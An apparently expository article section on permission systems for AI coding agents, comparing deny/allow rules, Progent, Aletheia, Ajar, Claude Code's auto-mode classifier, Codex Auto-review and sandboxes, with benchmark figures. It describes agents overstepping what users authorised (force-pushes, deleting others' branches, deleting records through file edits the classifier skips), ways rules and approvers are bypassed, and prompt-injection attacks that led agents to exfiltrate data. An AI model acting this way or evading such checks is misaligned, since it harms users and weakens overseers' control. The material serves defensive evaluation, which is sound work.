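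### Deny, ask, allow

Several rules can match the same command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which force a prompt, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for all commands that use `aws`, Amazon's tool for managing cloud services, overrides an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Codex also applies the strictest matching rule.

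With this order, an allow rule in any settings file, whether a developer's, a project's or an organization's, can't override a deny rule. Anthropic documents one exception. On a machine with no organization-managed settings or team login, an installed extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

In unclear cases, Claude Code also applies deny rules more readily than allow rules. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so reading it involves two paths. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, and a deny rule applies if either does. When a developer opens a downloaded project that includes its own settings, the deny rules in those settings apply at once, but the allow rules apply only after the developer confirms that they trust the folder.

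### Six commands and one rule file

The following Claude Code settings contain five rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)", "Read(./.env)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git branch *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)", "Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent proposes six commands in manual mode with no sandbox active. In this mode, the harness prompts the user about any command that no rule covers, unless the command is on a built-in list of harmless ones.

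| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | The allow rule matches with or without further text after `test`. |
| `git push origin --delete old-login` | Refused | The deny rule for `git push` comes before the allow rule for `git`. |
| `git branch -D old-login` | Asks | The ask rule for `git branch` also comes before the allow rule. |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Asks | An allow rule covers the first part, but no rule covers the second. |
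| `cat .env` | Refused | `cat` is normally harmless, but the harness recognizes that it would read a denied file. |
| `python3 cleanup.py` | Asks | No rule matches, and Python is not on the built-in list. |

The second command deletes a branch from the shared server, and the third deletes one from the user's own disk. This file would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's branch-cleaning incident if the agent had written the deletion that way. However, it also blocks every ordinary push. The user can't fix this by allowing `git push origin main`, since an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. A deny rule that matched only deletions would have to match the command's options as well as its first words. Anthropic calls patterns that constrain a command's arguments fragile. It suggests using a hook instead, which is a user-supplied program that inspects the full command before it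 runs.

The fourth command shows how a rule file can grow in ways the user didn't plan. If the user answers "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for each part of the line that needed approval, which here is only `npm publish`. The user may think they have approved testing and then publishing, but the saved rule also lets the agent publish without running the tests.

### What happens to a command nobody listed

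An allowlist fails closed. If a command matches no rule, the harness asks the user for approval, or refuses the command in a mode that never asks. A denylist fails open, so if a user allows all of `Bash` and denies only `git push *`, the harness runs every command it doesn't recognize as a push.

Whoever writes an allowlist has to name the commands that the project uses, and any command left out triggers a prompt. With a denylist, they have to foresee every harmful command and every way of writing it, and missing one can harm whatever the list was meant to protect. Both Claude Code and Codex start from an allowlist, which in Claude Code is the built-in set of harmless commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a strict setting in which Codex automatically runs only reads known to be safe.

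Commands that seem harmless can be risky to put on an allowlist. The program `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete the files it finds or start other programs. Claude Code asks the user for approval before using those options, even if the user has written an allow rule for `find *`.

Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The same program can run in a form the pattern doesn't match. Similarly, a deny rule for `.env` stops Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. Rashidi's survey cites a study of 1,709 denylists published on GitHub, which found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

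Deny rules are still useful against overeager actions and mistakes, where the agent usually proposes the obvious command, but they are much weaker against an attacker.

### Interpreters and build tools

An allowlist blocks commands that are not on it, but each entry permits everything the listed command can do. `ls` can do very little. `python`, however, is an interpreter that runs whatever instructions a script contains, which can include starting programs that the deny rules forbid. A rule that allows `python *` therefore comes close to allowing everything.

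Build tools and test runners have the same property, though their names sound more limited. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file defines as its test, and an agent that is allowed to edit the project can usually edit that file too. Programs that prepare a development environment and then run a second command inside it are broader still. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule for `devbox run *` covers any command after `run`, including one that deletes the whole directory, and recommends naming the inner command, as in `devbox run npm test`. This narrower rule excludes the deletion command but still allows whatever the project defines as its test.

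Developers can't just leave these programs off the list, because an agent that writes Python has to run it to find out whether it works, and a prompt for each run would bring back the interruptions that the rules were meant to remove. Command rules can control whether an interpreter starts, but something else has to limit what it does afterwards. In Codex, that is normally the sandbox. However, a Codex allow rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` removes both the prompt and the sandbox for those commands.

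### The rules people write

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a handwritten rule had a very broad one (48 of 49.5 percentage points). If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of all active users still had a very broad rule, and so an allowlist that would stop very little.

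At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among "a sizable minority" of internal users, who allowed all commands beginning with "python", though they give no percentage. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its sandbox and approvals switched off. The researchers attribute overly permissive rules to frustration with Codex's default restrictions.

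Both companies published these findings while presenting a model-based approver as the better choice. The figures are still easier to trust than a test of the approver itself, because they come from settings that users chose. When its approver is active, Claude Code now ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since they would let commands skip the approver. It restores these rules when the user changes mode.

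### Policies over tools and arguments

Rashidi notes that the enforcement mechanisms in his survey assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in writing the policy. One response is to relieve the user of most of the writing. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. The rules apply to tool calls with separate, named arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. A rule can allow messages to only one recipient, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

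In their main example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the assistant only to search for that email. The assistant finds that Alice wants a summary of recent mail posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. It now needs permission to read mail, look up the account and post a message, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the assistant learns the account name, the model proposes a narrower policy that permits messages only to that account.

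Progent handles widening and narrowing differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, checks this, and Progent applies narrowings automatically. An expansion needs approval. Suppose one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model falls for it and proposes to allow `send_email`. The solver identifies the proposal as an expansion, and the call stays blocked unless someone approves it. The model can be deceived into asking for more authority but can't grant it.

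Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an assistant reads, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The user can send these updates to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Approving them all removes the protection, and sending them to a person has the same weaknesses as confirmation prompts, though with far fewer questions.

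*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten Progent policies are error-prone and that automatic updates depend on the model correctly filtering out malicious instructions. The solver addresses much of the second objection, but it does not detect a first policy that is too broad, because it compares each policy with the previous one and not with what the task requires.

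Progent's approach also fits some tools better than others. A rule for an email tool can check the recipient field, but a shell tool takes an entire command as one argument, so a rule about that argument is again a pattern over text. Claude Code's rules have the same limit. Its deny and ask rules can match named arguments of many tools, but it ignores such a rule for the command text of `Bash` because a compound command could get around it.

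### Removing one permission at a time

Another way to find an excessive permission is to remove it and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to instruction files that projects supply to coding agents. These files explain how to build and test the project, but an attacker can also use them to request access that the work doesn't need.

Their example is a request to rename a function, in a project whose instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. A language model translates the upload into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the destination. Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox with all three, then once without each of them, starting from a fresh copy of the project every time. The agent receives the same instructions in all four runs. A permission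 *p* counts as unnecessary if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C)

where Y and Y₋ₚ are the results of the full run and the run without *p*, Pass means that a result passes the project's tests, and A(C) and A(C₋ₚ) are the operations that the two sandboxes allow. The last condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read the whole directory, removing its permission to read one file there changes nothing, and a successful run proves nothing.

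Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires very little access, so an upload is easy to identify as unnecessary. A file that legitimately describes how to publish a release could look suspicious for the same reason.

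The results for individual permissions also can't simply be combined. If an agent has two editing tools, Aletheia may find each one unnecessary because the agent can use the other, but removing both would make the task impossible. A failed run also doesn't prove that a permission was needed, since the agent may have failed for another reason.

In principle, developers could test their own allow rules in this way and delete those that their usual tasks don't need. This would help with forgotten rules but not with the most common broad ones. A project written in Python can't pass its tests without Python, so the experiment would show that the `python *` rule is necessary, but not how much else it allows.

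### How much authority a policy leaves open

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure that excess directly in *Ajar*. They argue that a low attack rate can hide a loose policy. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the harmful call for the harness to check, and the benchmark records a success even if the policy would have allowed the call.

In an example from AgentDojo, a user asks an assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added text to the notice instructing the assistant to redirect standing order 6 to another account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name has to allow both or refuse both.

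Ajar replays the correct solution to a task and, at each step, asks the defense whether it would allow various other calls. Some are necessary for the task. Others use the wrong file, amount or recipient, or a tool that the task doesn't need. Each unnecessary call *c* has a weight *w(c)* of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effects can be undone and whether they reach other people or involve money. Leakage is the weighted share of unnecessary calls that the defense allows:

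leakage = Σ *w(c)* over allowed unnecessary calls / Σ *w(c)* over all unnecessary calls

Suppose there are three unnecessary calls: two harmless reads with a weight of 1 each and a transfer to a stranger with a weight of 27. A defense that allows both reads and blocks the transfer has a leakage of 2/29, or about 7%. One that blocks the reads and allows the transfer has a leakage of 27/29, or about 93%. A second score, sufficiency, is the share of necessary calls that the defense allows. A defense that refuses every call has zero leakage, but its sufficiency is also zero.

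Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and applied them to five defenses: Progent; Claude Code's auto mode; AC4A, in which a model writes one access policy per task; CaMeL, which tracks where each value in a call came from; and Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call. The table shows results for these defenses, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the deciding model, and for two allowlists built from the known solutions. The last column is the percentage-point change in task completion when the defense was switched on.

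| Defense | Leakage | Sufficiency | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | – | −3.4 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 |
| Allowlist of exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | – |

The first allowlist permits exactly the tools that each task needs, but still leaves more than a third of the weighted excess open. The second also fixes the tools' arguments and leaves almost none, but nobody could write it before the agent starts because it requires knowing the solution.

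Progent's policies fell between the two. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct amount, 1,200, but also 0 and 0.01. Updating the policy during a task reduced leakage, which rose from 10.3% to 16.1% when Sharma and colleagues froze the first policy. Sufficiency barely changed. The updates also made Progent inconsistent. In 16 cases, it allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task and refused it at another.

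Auto mode's leakage is high partly because Anthropic designed it to target irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, while Ajar also counts harmless reads that the task doesn't need. But Ajar gives those reads little weight, and auto mode would also have allowed the calls needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks. The measurement covers only the calls that Claude agreed to propose, and the tasks involve banking, travel, messaging and office work, not programming.

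The four defenses with leakage between 8% and 11% are too close to rank, because their confidence intervals overlap and repeated runs changed some verdicts. About 73% of the labels also rest on Ajar's own rules for what a task needs rather than on a check by AgentDojo. Open authority is also not the same as harm, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't test whether a tighter policy would have stopped an attack that a looser one let through, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer succeeded against the undefended agent they used.

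## Approval by a second model

A deny rule compares text, so it can't distinguish deleting the branch the user wanted gone from deleting a colleague's. A model-based approver can check whether the user's request covers the command. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way. Trębacz and colleagues didn't leave the decision to the agent itself because its job is to complete the task, which they say creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

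### Which actions auto mode checks

Many actions in auto mode run without a check by the approver, which Anthropic calls a classifier. These include file reads and searches, actions that match the user's narrower allow rules, and edits to files inside the project. Checking every edit would slow down ordinary programming, and the user can review edits later through version control.

The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. It also judges handoffs to subagents, which are agents that take over part of a task. A subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorized to the subagent. The classifier therefore checks the handoff before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It reviews the subagent's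 actions again at the end, and if it finds a problem, the main agent gets a warning with the results.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a downloaded project can't switch on auto mode because the harness ignores that setting in the project's own files. Only the user or the organization can make that choice.

### What the classifier reads

For each action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed one. The harness removes all of the agent's prose and all tool output. In the branch-cleaning incident, the classifier would have received the request to "clean up old branches", the command that listed the remote branches and the command to delete some of them, but not the list itself.

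Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because the agent could write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. If such an instruction leads the agent to upload the project's passwords, the classifier receives the upload but not the instruction, and can block the upload because the user didn't request it.

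The agent still reads the planted instruction, so Anthropic added a separate probe that scans tool results before they reach the agent. The probe adds a warning to any result that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. A successful attack has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and then produce a tool call that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

Removing tool results also removes evidence the classifier sometimes needs. If an agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager test cases. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

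By August 2026, Anthropic had restored a few facts about the environment to the classifier's input. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and the status of the destination (public, private or trusted) before a push. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that also receives a report of the command's effects.

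The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can change: a description of the trusted environment, a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a list of exceptions. By default, the trusted environment includes only the git repository in which the agent is working. The classifier checks each action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's request. It must judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents, which a prefix rule for `python` would not check.

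A clear request from the user normally overrides a block rule. Anthropic has since made an exception for sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which it says the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier decides in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier processes the input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The inputs to the two stages differ only in the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the processing from the first stage.

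Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless calls. At Anthropic's published rates, the fast filter flags 8.5% of them, or 850, and the other 9,150 run immediately. The slower reasoning stage then clears 810 of the flagged calls and blocks 40, or 0.4% of the total. It therefore removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms while running on fewer than one call in ten.

The reasoning stage also clears some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught:

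| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Misses rise from 18 to 57 for the synthetic cases and from three or four to about nine for the real overeager actions. The fast filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, so it is presumably an average over several runs. On these figures, the reasoning step let through five or six dangerous real actions that the fast filter would have stopped. Anthropic accepted this because a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless call in twelve would be very hard to work with.

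The 17% is imprecise because the sample is so small. If the classifier missed nine of 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The figure could also be biased, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and if those are also harder for a model to notice, the true miss rate is higher. Qu and colleagues add that vendors' own tests cover only one agent on a closed set of cases.

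Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% figure include the file reads and project edits that never reach the classifier. If they do, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a rejection message with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to one retry, and the user may never learn of it.

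Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits are meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Wrongful blocks alone would rarely trigger the higher limit, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to produce 20 of them. The limit of three is easier to reach by accident, because an agent that retries a legitimate command in a slightly different form may be wrongly blocked each time.

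Claude Code can run in a headless mode, without a user interface, for example as a step in an automated script. There may then be nobody to ask, so the harness ends the process if the agent reaches either limit. This is the safe choice for a dangerous action, but a series of mistaken blocks would also end a harmless job partway through.

Gusto, which Anthropic lists as a user of auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure counts justified and wrongful blocks together, so by itself it doesn't show that the classifier stops actions it should stop or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks.

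### Related remarks mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. It relied on a remark that seemed to permit the action, without checking how much the remark covered.

In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent then tried to force-push. Tidying a pull request can involve a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

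The classifier is good at recognizing what a command would change but poor at deciding whether the command belongs to A, the set of authorized actions in Qu and colleagues' formal definition of an overeager action. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separates these two judgments when it grades an agent's behavior after the fact. One score measures how far the agent went beyond the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. Another measures how harmful and how reversible the unauthorized actions were. For the force-push, the mandate score would depend on whether the user would recognize it as part of what they had asked for. Anthropic's classifier has to judge both authorization and danger in a single decision.

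The user's words strongly influence that decision. To measure auto mode, Sharma and colleagues instructed Claude to propose particular calls. When they put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't write, auto mode allowed some calls and blocked others. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, it allowed every call. This is mostly what users want, since a person who asks for a payment expects the agent to make it. But if the classifier misreads a remark as a request, there may be little else to stop the action.

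*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge authorization when the permissions are written out for them. Each of its 50 scenarios has one operation, such as a refund, in four versions that differ only in who has permitted what. For example, an active delegation allows the refund, but a revoked one doesn't. The operation is permitted in two versions of each scenario and forbidden in the other two, so a model that always approves or always blocks gets exactly half right.

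Two of the eight approvers tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, were right in all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because refunds don't look harmful. The experiment didn't include auto mode or Auto-review, and it gave every approver the relevant policy and evidence. Its best results suggest that a capable model can apply a clear grant of permission. An approver for coding agents has the harder job of deciding whether a casual remark granted permission and, if so, for what.

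Jing and colleagues also show that a broken approver can have a high block rate. In one setup, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to explain its decision in a structured format. In one run, it blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those counted as blocks only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. It also let through only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. After the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still blocked every forbidden operation and let through 71 lawful ones.

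Adding another approving model doesn't reliably help. On a set of 1,215 requests taken from real access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree prevented that mistake but also refused 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had approved. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in code review, where lenient models accepted at least 77% of wrong code and strict ones rejected at least 41% of correct code.

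### A stress test with ambiguous requests

At launch, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it knew too little about the environment, and recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench around both conditions. The benchmark has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel stale computing jobs, restart unhealthy services or remove old files from cloud storage. Some name the target exactly, and others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". In every case, there are items that the user may change and similarly named ones that the agent must leave alone.

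Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the agent, handled the requests in simulated environments with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second Claude model compared each action with a list of authorized targets, and a human checker agreed with that model in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Harmless | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
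| 160 judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The file edits are the most unusual finding. The simulation kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it opened the record and deleted the entry there. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project, so the classifier never evaluated these deletions. The agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade a check.

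This part of the result depends on how the researchers built the simulation. At most companies, editing a file in the project wouldn't cancel a job on a cluster. Ji and colleagues reply that some projects do manage servers or data through files in the repository, and the exemption could matter there. The same issue affects some of the 160 actions the classifier judged, because the agent also edited records with short scripts run from the shell.

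This complication doesn't affect branch cleanup, since the agent used only git commands. The classifier missed 17 of 22 dangerous actions there, or 77%. Anthropic uses almost the same request to illustrate what auto mode would block. Both can be right, because Anthropic's agent issued a broad deletion on the server, while many of the benchmark's dangerous actions were precise. Ji et al. found that the classifier rarely flagged a command to delete one particular branch belonging to a colleague, but did flag a command that deleted several branches on the server.

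They infer that the classifier reacts more to the scale of an action than to whether the user authorized that target. The results for high-stakes environments fit this explanation. When the request concerned production systems or remote branches, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier blocked more actions overall but was not much better at distinguishing the user's own items from other people's. Often it couldn't, because the ownership information was in the tool results that the harness withholds.

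Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% with no approver to 32.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Ji and colleagues don't present their 81.0% as a correction of Anthropic's 17%. Their benchmark repeatedly tests the classifier on the hardest distinctions, whereas Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also tested the version available in April 2026, before Anthropic began supplying more context about repositories. The benchmark is still the best independent evidence of how auto mode handles vague requests, and it points to the same weakness that Anthropic found in the cases its classifier missed.

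The false-block rate depends just as much on the kind of work. In the banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, auto mode refused 4 to 8 of the 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, or 1% to 3%. The four other defenses, using the same model, refused 17 to 102 of those calls. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the whole test on identical input, about 95% to 96% of auto mode's verdicts stayed the same.

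### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's approver, Auto-review, has a narrower job because Codex relies mainly on its sandbox to restrict the agent. Auto-review judges only escalations, which are the agent's requests to do something the sandbox forbids. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

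The reviewer is a Codex agent and gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed. The only thing withheld is the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. Auto-review can therefore confirm that a job name came from a real query, which auto mode can't, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic's experiments favored the shorter input, but they used Anthropic's own classifier and test cases, so they don't show that a shorter input would work better for OpenAI's reviewer.

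After a denial, the agent may continue only with a substantially safer approach and otherwise has to ask the user. Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. It reports timeouts separately, since an unfinished review doesn't show whether the action was safe. The user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. This directly addresses the consent problem, because the approval can't extend to similar actions. Auto-review checks the retry again with the user's approval as part of the evidence, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

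Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026, using escalations that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Of the 720 escalations in their illustrative snapshot, it approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The remaining 0.9% is a false-block rate only if the users were right to approve those requests. People review prompts poorly, so some of the denials may have been correct. The figure is also not comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, because Auto-review judges only the small share of actions that try to leave a sandbox, while auto mode judges shell commands of every kind.

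Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test dangerous actions because real traffic contains too few. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection when the attacks were limited to running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data, but 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They don't report how many cases they used to calculate any of these rates.

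OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because it was measured on invented cases rather than real ones. Anthropic's classifier did much better on invented attempts to send data out than on real overeager actions, and the same could be true of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's cautions are more informative than a comparison of the two rates. Both human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this type of approver ever to provide firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

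### The tests that Anthropic published in August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published several new tests. In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the planted commands (89%), while the testers refused 143. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and 110 got past both. Having these testers review every command the classifier allowed would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

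The test was easy for the classifier in one respect, because the user had presumably said nothing that resembled consent to a planted command. The classifier therefore had little chance to make its usual mistake, so the 89% measures how well it recognizes danger. It still let through one clearly dangerous command in nine.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval. The difference may not be due to the mode itself, because users chose their own mode and those who picked manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The pipeline may also flag different kinds of session in each mode.

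Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and advice on strengthening the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it mainly by supplying more context about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks it had withheld.

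Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the ones Apollo withheld are better evidence. On those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its earlier miss rate on them was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. Anthropic says the 7% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

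### Prompt injection and the comparison with Codex

The announcement includes a comparison with OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injection on Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

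| Product and model | With the approver | With no approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, while 42 of 720 succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With no approver at all (last column), attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time, or about two in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test provides very little evidence about how well its classifier works.

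For Codex, the rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83%, or from 137 successful attacks to 42. The setting without an approver also has no sandbox, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from Auto-review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the results.

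Zero successes also doesn't rule out successful attacks. The 720 attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, which limits the variety of attacks tested. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks aimed at the current model might do better. Within three weeks of the announcement, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on the current model. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, writes that Rehberger's attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. These rates are very imprecise because the samples were tiny (one attack succeeded in three of five runs), but even a few successes show that the protection is incomplete. According to Crosley, the response to Rehberger's report recommended isolation by the operating system together with control over outgoing network traffic.

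## Sandboxes for files and processes

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach, regardless of whether the command seems dangerous. The limits also apply to whatever a script does after a command rule has allowed it to start.

### A boundary that child processes inherit

To open a file, a program must send the kernel, the central part of the operating system, a request called a system call. The kernel normally checks only whether the user's account has access, so a command from an agent can change any file that the user can change. In a sandbox, the kernel also checks the request against limits that the harness set before starting the command. If the request fails either check, the program receives an error.

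Commands usually start other commands. `npm test` might start a JavaScript program, which starts a shell, which runs a Python script. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that a command's limits also apply to every process descended from it. If the Python script tries to delete a file outside the workspace, it gets the same error as a deletion command the agent issued directly, whereas a deny rule would be matched only against the text `npm test`.

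### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

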